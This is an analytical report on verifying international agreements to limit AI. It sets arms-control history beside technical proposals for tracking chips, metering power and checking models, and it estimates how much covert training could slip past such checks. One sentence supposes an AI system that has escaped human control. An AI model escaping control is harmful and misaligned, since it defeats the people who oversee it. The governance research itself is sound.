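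People can distrust a rival country and still want to cooperate with it. China Pulse's respondents placed technological innovation among the main areas of both common interest and threat between the two countries. In June 2025 the Committee of 100, an American civic group, found that most Americans favoured cooperation with China on issues affecting both countries, as reported in The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). The *Beyond Killer Robots* respondents who put so little trust in China rated their confidence in international rules and institutions at an average of 5.09 out of 7. Voters might therefore accept an agreement that relied on inspections more readily than one that relied on China's promises.

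Public opinion could also make a dispute harder to end. The Carter Center and Emory University's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026), based on the same survey of 2,506 people, found support for retaliating against new American tariffs or export sanctions even if this harmed China's economy. If that support lasted through a real crisis, an American threat to cut off chips would be less likely to win concessions than one would expect from comparing the two sides' losses.

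But people can tell a pollster that they support restraint or would accept hardship without giving anything up. The position on superintelligence that 64% of Americans endorsed doesn't mention the drawbacks of a delay or whether China would also stop. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to contradict their government. None of these surveys sampled the officials who would negotiate an agreement, and officials can act against public opinion for years. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a sign that concern about AI was influencing policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, nine months before the Future of Life Institute published its 64% figure.

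## The record of arms control: why verification has so often blocked agreement

An agreement to limit AI would need public support, and each government would also need to be satisfied that the other was complying. Rivals have found this difficult with most kinds of weapon. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count even includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

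In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find the scarcity of agreements puzzling because arming is so expensive. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of global output. Two rivals that cut their forces in step could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can remove that fear by admitting inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can use. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

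### How much a rival needs to see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide a set of benefits in every period. One of them can try to arm in secret, and the other watches for signs of this. If the watching state relies only on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages, the two can make a deal against arming when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose. *S* is what the deal saves the two states together by preventing an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to all of it as a reward for compliance. The cheat forfeits the reward if its arming succeeds, which has probability λ in each period and is obvious at once. It also forfeits the reward if the rival detects the arming before it succeeds, which has probability τ. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. An attempt costs *k*, a newly armed state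 can expect *W*, and a state can expect *V* if its rival catches it and the deal ends. Both states value a benefit in the next period at δ times its value now.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, *k* is 0.02, *S* is 1 and *W* − *V* is 6. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.02, or 0.55. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.55 when τ is about 0.53. The watching state therefore needs at least a 53% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. The table shows how this minimum changes with the speed of arming and the advantage it brings.

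| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a period (λ) | Gain from being armed (*W* − *V*) | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 24% |
| 10% | 3 | 20% |
| 10% | 6 | 53% |
| 15% | 6 | 86% |

A limit can be easier to check than a ban. A few secret nuclear weapons make little difference if each side may keep a hundred, but they could be decisive if neither side may have any. An agreement on AI would be hardest to check if secret work could quickly produce a system that gave its owner a decisive lead.

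If the watching state's own intelligence would catch only 30% of attempts to arm, the deal in the example needs inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that inspections would always solve the problem if they revealed only whether the other state was arming. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see any arming as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by signing, however tempted the other state was to cheat.

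Real inspectors also learn things that would help the watching state in a conflict. Suppose the benefits in the example are worth 20 in total. In a conflict now, the watching state could expect 15 and the other state 4. Once armed, the other state could expect 10. By Coe and Vaynman's formula for deals with inspections, the deal fails if the inspectors' discoveries raise the watching state's expected payoff from a conflict from 15 to more than about 15.4. Beyond that point, however the benefits are divided, either the watching state would rather attack or the inspected state would rather shut out the inspectors and arm. In this example, inspections have to raise the chance of detection to at least 53% while raising the watching state's expected payoff from a conflict by less than 3%.

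This is a commitment problem like those in the bargaining models, except that the inspecting state is the one that cannot make a believable promise. It may intend not to use what it learns, but the other side cannot hold it to that. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both states can arm and both admit inspectors.

The model also leaves out false alarms, in which monitoring makes an innocent state look guilty. Frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, because a state that complied might still face punishment. This could be a serious problem for AI if permitted training runs look much like forbidden ones.

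### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since some of the negotiations succeeded and others may have failed partly for other reasons.

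Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had hidden much of its earlier work so well that inspectors discovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States would therefore have needed access to almost everything before it believed Iraq had disarmed. That included Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam.

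The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to Saddam's palaces and the security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

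Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This goes further than their evidence, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for disarming him. But the case does show that a state without banned weapons may refuse inspections for the same reason as a state that has them, to protect other secrets, and that outsiders can't easily tell which it is.

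Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one without inspections. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 didn't provide for inspections. They held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, although *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) notes that Germany and Japan cheated on their commitments.

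Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. The Allies' supervision of German disarmament after 1918 had already shown that such inspections could work. But Britain did not want anyone to inspect its own forces. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that inspections would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth. The United States feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

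The Cold War offers the best evidence that states can overcome the problem of verification. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. These travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites, so the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about stealth technology and radar.

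In the second round of talks, the United States asked to closely inspect only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals were using secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States needed only a good enough chance of catching them.

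Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets, and the CIA's use of UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq makes that harder. A deal can also exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Iran might have rejected a deal that opened the bases, since the inspectors' findings could also have helped an enemy choose targets.

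### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Battleships and missiles are easy to recognise, but some weapons resemble things that civilians use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this resemblance affects arms control. It sorts 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Some technologies changed category over time, which gives 29 cases. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes more secrets.

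| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles |
| Yes | Widely | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| No | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
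| No | Widely | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody can properly verify compliance.

Nuclear technology avoids the dead zone, even though a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An inspector at such a plant learns almost nothing about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal commercial nuclear secrets, but they saw no wider military danger. They also saw that inspections would help by showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

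A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States wanted inspections to tell the satellite launches from the missile tests, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two powers agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better spy satellites. Both changes probably helped, but they have different implications for AI. People can invent better sensors, whereas the differences between missiles and space rockets came from decisions that neither government made for the sake of arms control.

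Advances in space technology made it harder to tell anti-satellite weapons from peaceful spacecraft. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Three sets of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could reveal too much about American forces.

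Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Signs that a system is meant for military use are likely to lie deep in its code, and states would hesitate to show that code to a rival because so many of their weapons and products will use the same methods. They suggest agreements on how states behave rather than on what they possess. A state could then detect a violation by its effects, but only after the damage was done. Late detection might be tolerable for a rule against attacking hospitals with AI-directed drones, but it would be of little use against a system that had already escaped human control.

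The forecast is less certain than it sounds. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, so AI was not among the 24 they studied, and the dead zone from which they extrapolate contains only five cases. The forecast also concerns agreements that would restrict military AI while leaving civilian AI alone. A limit on the capability of all AI systems, military and civilian, would not require inspectors to tell the two apart.

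Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to avoid having to distinguish civilian trucks from army transport. The economic cost would have been absurd. Limiting only the most advanced AI systems would sacrifice far less than giving up AI altogether, but it would still rule out valuable civilian uses to make the agreement easier to check.

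Large AI systems also need data centres, which are much easier to see than code. Satellite images helped Cottier and Bye roughly estimate the computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus. Such images might be enough to reveal an enormous new site, but they don't show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors would need other tools for that, and the tools would have to protect the operator's secrets.

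### A treaty that hid cheating and one that survived hostility

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A laboratory can grow dangerous microbes with the same equipment it uses to make vaccines. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. The programme went unconfirmed for well over a decade, until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

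The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before it negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, largely because it saw little military use for them. It could therefore accept a ban that it could not enforce. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would take a much greater risk by signing a similar agreement.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, survived much worse relations. From 2011 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In early 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits in the years that followed.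 The department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It based this judgment on intelligence alone, without inspectors in Russia.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's condition, Russia had little to gain from cheating (*W* − *V* was small), because a few more warheads would not have changed the balance between two such large arsenals. It also knew that American satellites would probably notice a big increase. Biological weapons were harder to detect, because nobody outside the laboratories could see what the Soviet Union was making. The comparison suggests that rivals could more easily keep to a cap on the number of large data centres than to a ban on a particular kind of AI research.

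### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic arsenals without a legal limit for the first time since 1972. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never answered Russia. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new treaty rather than an extension of the old limits (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

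*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Those six months passed without progress. A source told *Kommersant* that the two governments were not discussing the subject in August (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

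The American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the deployed American and Russian arsenals could nearly double if each side fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it considers that highly unlikely. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each side will have more reason to plan for the worst.

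This failure arose because the governments wanted different agreements, not because of verification, since Russia offered to keep the limits without any. Washington wants to include China, which has just over 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China's smaller arsenal gives it less reason to accept limits. China would be unlikely to welcome a freeze that left it so far behind, and a state that trails in AI might object to a pause for the same reason.

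*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that verification becomes the main problem only once both sides are open to a deal. The Cuban Missile Crisis convinced American and Soviet leaders that they needed a deal, and nothing comparable has frightened today's leaders. Each government also worries that if it looks eager for a deal, its rivals will demand concessions on other issues. Russia tied its return to New START to American support for Ukraine, and in 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. An agreement on AI could become a bargaining chip in the same disputes.

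### Whether enemies can keep an agreement

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that better inspections would not help. He believes that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to overturn it, so they have no common interest in stability. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain, for example, but has no need to. Trachtenberg also points out that the Soviet Union cheated repeatedly, and that its greatest build-up of missiles able to destroy American weapons came after the two powers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

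Opposed goals do not rule out a deal, however. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whatever one state gains in the underlying dispute, the other loses, but both can still benefit from an agreement because it lets them spend less on arms or avoid fighting. Trachtenberg would need to show that Russia and China value military superiority more than those benefits. That may be true of China's nuclear build-up, but it doesn't follow merely from China's wish to change the world order.

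Cheating has not always ended cooperation either. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that in the 1980s the Soviet Union was violating two earlier agreements, one with a new missile and the other with a large radar. American critics wanted these violations settled before the United States signed anything else. The United States negotiated the INF Treaty anyway, and the Soviet Union did not address the violations until 1989. The treaty removed a whole class of missiles for about three decades, until Russia broke it and the United States withdrew in 2019. That seems a good result for an agreement between states that did not trust each other.

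Some agreements are useful even while a party is breaking them. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to photograph one another's territory from the air. The United States had suspected Russia of violating it since at least 2010, but Egel and Vaynman note that flights under the treaty helped the United States respond to Russian actions in Ukraine in 2014. It could share the photographs without revealing its own intelligence sources. The United States later withdrew because of the suspected violations and lost this source of information.

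Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that doubt about a rival can make an agreement more likely. Suppose a state gains 4 from cooperation, or 3 after paying for inspections. If its rival cheats, the state loses 9 without inspections but only 1 with them, because they reveal the cheating sooner. The table shows the average value of a deal with and without inspections.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections |
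|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7.7 | −0.6 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.6 |

A state will not sign an arms control agreement if it is nearly sure its rival will cheat. If a new leader or political unrest makes it less sure, a deal with strong inspections becomes worth the risk, even though it still doesn't trust the rival. In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty was signed, Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. States that expect each other to comply have little need for inspections, but if they begin to have doubts, they may write down an informal understanding and add some light reporting.

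This is encouraging for cooperation on AI, because Washington and Beijing would not have to become friends first. But political change can also bring in a government that abandons its predecessor's agreements. And inspections can limit the harm from being cheated only if both sides can safely accept them, which brings back Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

### Which agreements governments sign

Past agreements may make success look easier than it is, because governments usually sign only those they expect to work. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 held up fairly well partly because battleships were easy to see. Their record is little guide to whether a treaty on bombers, which the powers never signed, would have lasted. Gray's remark implies a further bias, because if states mostly promise to do what they would have done anyway, high compliance does not prove that the promises changed anything.

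Vaynman and Volpe reduce the first problem by including failed negotiations and examining every technology on their list, not just those with famous treaties. They still can't study negotiations that governments thought too hopeless to begin. Coe and Vaynman avoid the second problem in theory by considering only states that would arm without a deal, but it is much harder to know what a real government would have done.

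Failed talks can also be misleading evidence, because a government that doesn't want an agreement can demand inspections it knows its rival will refuse, and then blame verification. The private documents are therefore the strongest part of Coe and Vaynman's evidence. British ministers and Saddam's officials expressed their worries about inspectors in meetings they did not expect outsiders to read about, so they had little reason to pretend.

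The INF talks are the closest to a fair test, because the same two states failed to agree on the same missiles and then succeeded a few years later. In between, however, the United States found a way to inspect that exposed fewer secrets, and Gorbachev came to power. Coe and Vaynman emphasise the lower risk of inspections, while Vaynman's later book emphasises political uncertainty, and one case cannot show which mattered more. If the inspection method was decisive, better inspection tools could make an AI agreement possible between governments that remain hostile. If the change of leadership mattered more, those tools would still be worth developing in advance, because a political opening might not last long enough to invent them.

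## Technical studies: what could be verified about AI

Researchers are looking for an AI counterpart to the missile sensor that helped make the INF inspections acceptable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three questions: where the chips are, whether known chips are being used for a forbidden training run, and whether the model a state submits for testing is the one it actually uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent "layers" of evidence. Three are technical (security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters), and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

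### Where the chips are

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips. Each state would first declare the chips it already has. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Officials would register new chips at the factory and track them to a declared site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which aim to catch an operator actively deceiving inspectors, are not yet feasible.

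Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This method requires no site visits, but it works only if nobody can extract the key, and existing chips probably need better protection against tampering.

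The United States may soon require something of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, would give the government a year to make exporters equip advanced chips with a security mechanism. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic audits. Rehman argues that audits should instead come at short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

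The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the House bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days, though it was not yet law.

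The act would help Washington find exported American chips, but would give Beijing no information about chips inside the United States. In July, China objected to the plan to add the act and two other chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An agreement between the two countries would need a system that both could use, and China may be slower to accept such a system if the United States first uses the technology to enforce export controls.

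A state's first declaration of its AI chips would be hard to check because so many are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of all the chips.

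Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because such sites need distinctive cooling equipment. One program for recognising data centres found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

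Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) considers a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from MIRI would leave unregistered. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find illegal loads of this size. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used grid measurements to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

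The records would not settle every case. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios American inspectors would need to make about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as the country's workplace safety inspectors make now. A foreign government would also need access to its rival's electricity data, which would show how much power arms factories and other sensitive sites use.

### What the chips are doing

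Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check how chips at known sites are used. The operator records the work each chip does. The verifier re-runs a random sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust and compares the results. Measurements at the site help show whether the records account for all the chips' activity. The site passes if the hours of unexplained chip activity are too few for a forbidden training run.

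A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The groups could still answer users' questions, because that takes little outside communication, but they could not efficiently work together on one large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

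Baker and colleagues think features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. A secure processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. It would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But China and the United States would each have to believe that the other's processor contained no hidden means of spying.

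Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a network tap to avoid this problem. The tap covers every cable between a data centre and the outside world and turns the passing data into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change but don't reveal what the data are. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the operator can monitor the connection to make sure nothing else is sent. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

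The tap would not stop forbidden training inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the resulting model out unnoticed. It is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and used software to flag anything that differed. The software needed no examples of cheating, and it caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier classifiers were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary tests but did much worse against some disguises that were not in their training data.

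The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each of 100,000 separately monitored chips at a site produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. The method also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings are not honest, it can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapted to it.

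Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume a more determined cheat and ask how much hidden work a power meter could rule out. The same calculation can use more or less energy, so the same meter reading can fit different amounts of work. They conclude from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips that, in the worst case, a meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) If the verifier can also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure falls to 5.9%.

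### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit one model for safety tests and deploy another. Nvidia's chips already offer "confidential computing", a protected mode that runs only code approved by both the developer and the tester and hides each one's data from the other. The tester could use it to examine a model and confirm that the developer runs the same one elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

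A checker can also re-run samples of a model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose among the likely ones. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had the operator and the checker use the same random numbers. A checker with a trusted copy of the model could then predict more than 98% of the tokens exactly. When an operator secretly substituted a compressed version of the model, the method detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The method adds no overhead for the operator, and checking a text takes less computing than writing it.

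Karvonen and colleagues have released the software, which anyone can already use to check companies that run open-weight models. For a secret model, the checker's copy would have to sit in a data centre that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for such a data centre by proving that a computation was correct without revealing the model. But one recent system takes about 44 minutes per token for a small model, or about nine days for a 300-token answer.

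Even a perfect match shows only that the tested model is the one in use. The tests may still miss dangerous abilities, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing models too immature to verify many important properties.

### What insiders could report

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and can expose violations of any kind. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18% when 20 people know and 87% when 200 know. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but a state can frighten everyone at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge staff. Intelligence agencies can operate without the other state's consent, but they may be unable to show their evidence to third parties without exposing their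 sources.

### What is ready and what it would reveal

The verification methods that states could use soonest tend to reveal the most about their AI work. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, so two governments willing to admit inspectors could start quickly. Governments unwilling to do so would have to wait for less revealing tools, most of which need years of development.

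| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now, with many inspectors | Number and type of chips, layout and security of the site |
| Location signals from chips | Not yet required, and feasibility disputed | Rough location of each chip |
| Satellite images | In use | Size and cooling of large sites |
| Electricity records | In use against theft, but not for treaties | Power use of many kinds of site |
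| Power sensors | Tested on single chips | Patterns of activity, perhaps details of a model |
| Network taps | Designed, with a demonstration device months away | Timing and fingerprints of data |
| Secure processors on chips | Under two years to develop one version, by a 2024 estimate | Little, unless they contain a back door |
| Re-running declared work | Software available for checking outputs, but secret models need a trusted data centre | Little, unless the data centre leaks |
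| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Anything the staff know |

Koopmanschap and Barten leave the cost of a full system to future research. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could share that research at fairly low risk. American and Soviet scientists shared similar research during the Cold War in the Joint Verification Experiment, which tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions and helped later arms control talks.

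### How much could go unseen

Suppose a state declares that it has a million H100s, roughly the number Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and promises that no training run will exceed 10²⁷ operations. Parshall calculates that a run of that size would take about 20,000 H100s working constantly for two years, or 40,000 for one year. The declared chips could therefore complete 25 such runs a year, and secretly using 4% of them would be enough to complete one.

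Power meters combined with re-running and the other restrictions leave up to 5.9% of capacity unexplained, equivalent to 59,000 chips. That is enough to complete a forbidden run in about eight months. The state may also have undeclared chips. If these equal 5% of its declared total, roughly the share of chips unaccounted for worldwide, it has another 50,000. Together, the unexplained capacity and the undeclared chips could complete the run in four to five months.

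These are upper limits, not estimates of how much states would cheat. The 5.9% comes from a different chip, and a state hiding work at declared sites would still have to get it past the network taps, inspectors and staff. Even if those checks stopped all hidden work there, the 50,000 undeclared chips could finish the run in less than ten months. Counting chips therefore matters more than any sensor. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail.

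A lower limit makes the task much harder. Proposals for a strict cap range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of a million declared chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 40,000 | 4% |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 400 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁴ operations | 40 | 0.004% |

Lower limits also leave less time to detect a violation, because a smaller training run can finish sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint collapses if violations are discovered too late.

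### Why the task gets harder

A fixed limit on computing goes out of date as developers learn to get the same results with less. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls more slowly. Parshall puts the improvement in training efficiency at about threefold a year now, and assumes it would be 1.5-fold under a strict agreement that also slowed research.

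The table starts with a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train. Today, training it over two years would require 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts of power. The table shows how soon the power needed would fall to 10 megawatts, the level at which detecting the site by satellite becomes unreliable.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the site needs only 10 megawatts | Time until it needs only 200 chips |
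|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (strict agreement) | 2.9 years | 11 years |
| 3-fold (current rate) | 1.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 13-fold (if training costs fell as fast as costs of use) | 5 months | 1.8 years |

The parties could lower the limit as efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel do this whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing. The European Commission can already revise the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. But each reduction brings more and smaller sites under the rules, which requires more inspectors.

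Developers can also spread one training run over many sites that exchange updates only occasionally. This adds some overhead, but the run can then be larger than any single building could support. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. This is another reason to count chips instead of buildings.

Developers can improve a finished model without another large training run by training it further on particular skills or letting it use more computing each time it answers. A limit on the original run does not cover these gains, so MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training. By Parshall's figures, four H100s could do that much in a year, and four chips are too few for any satellite to find.

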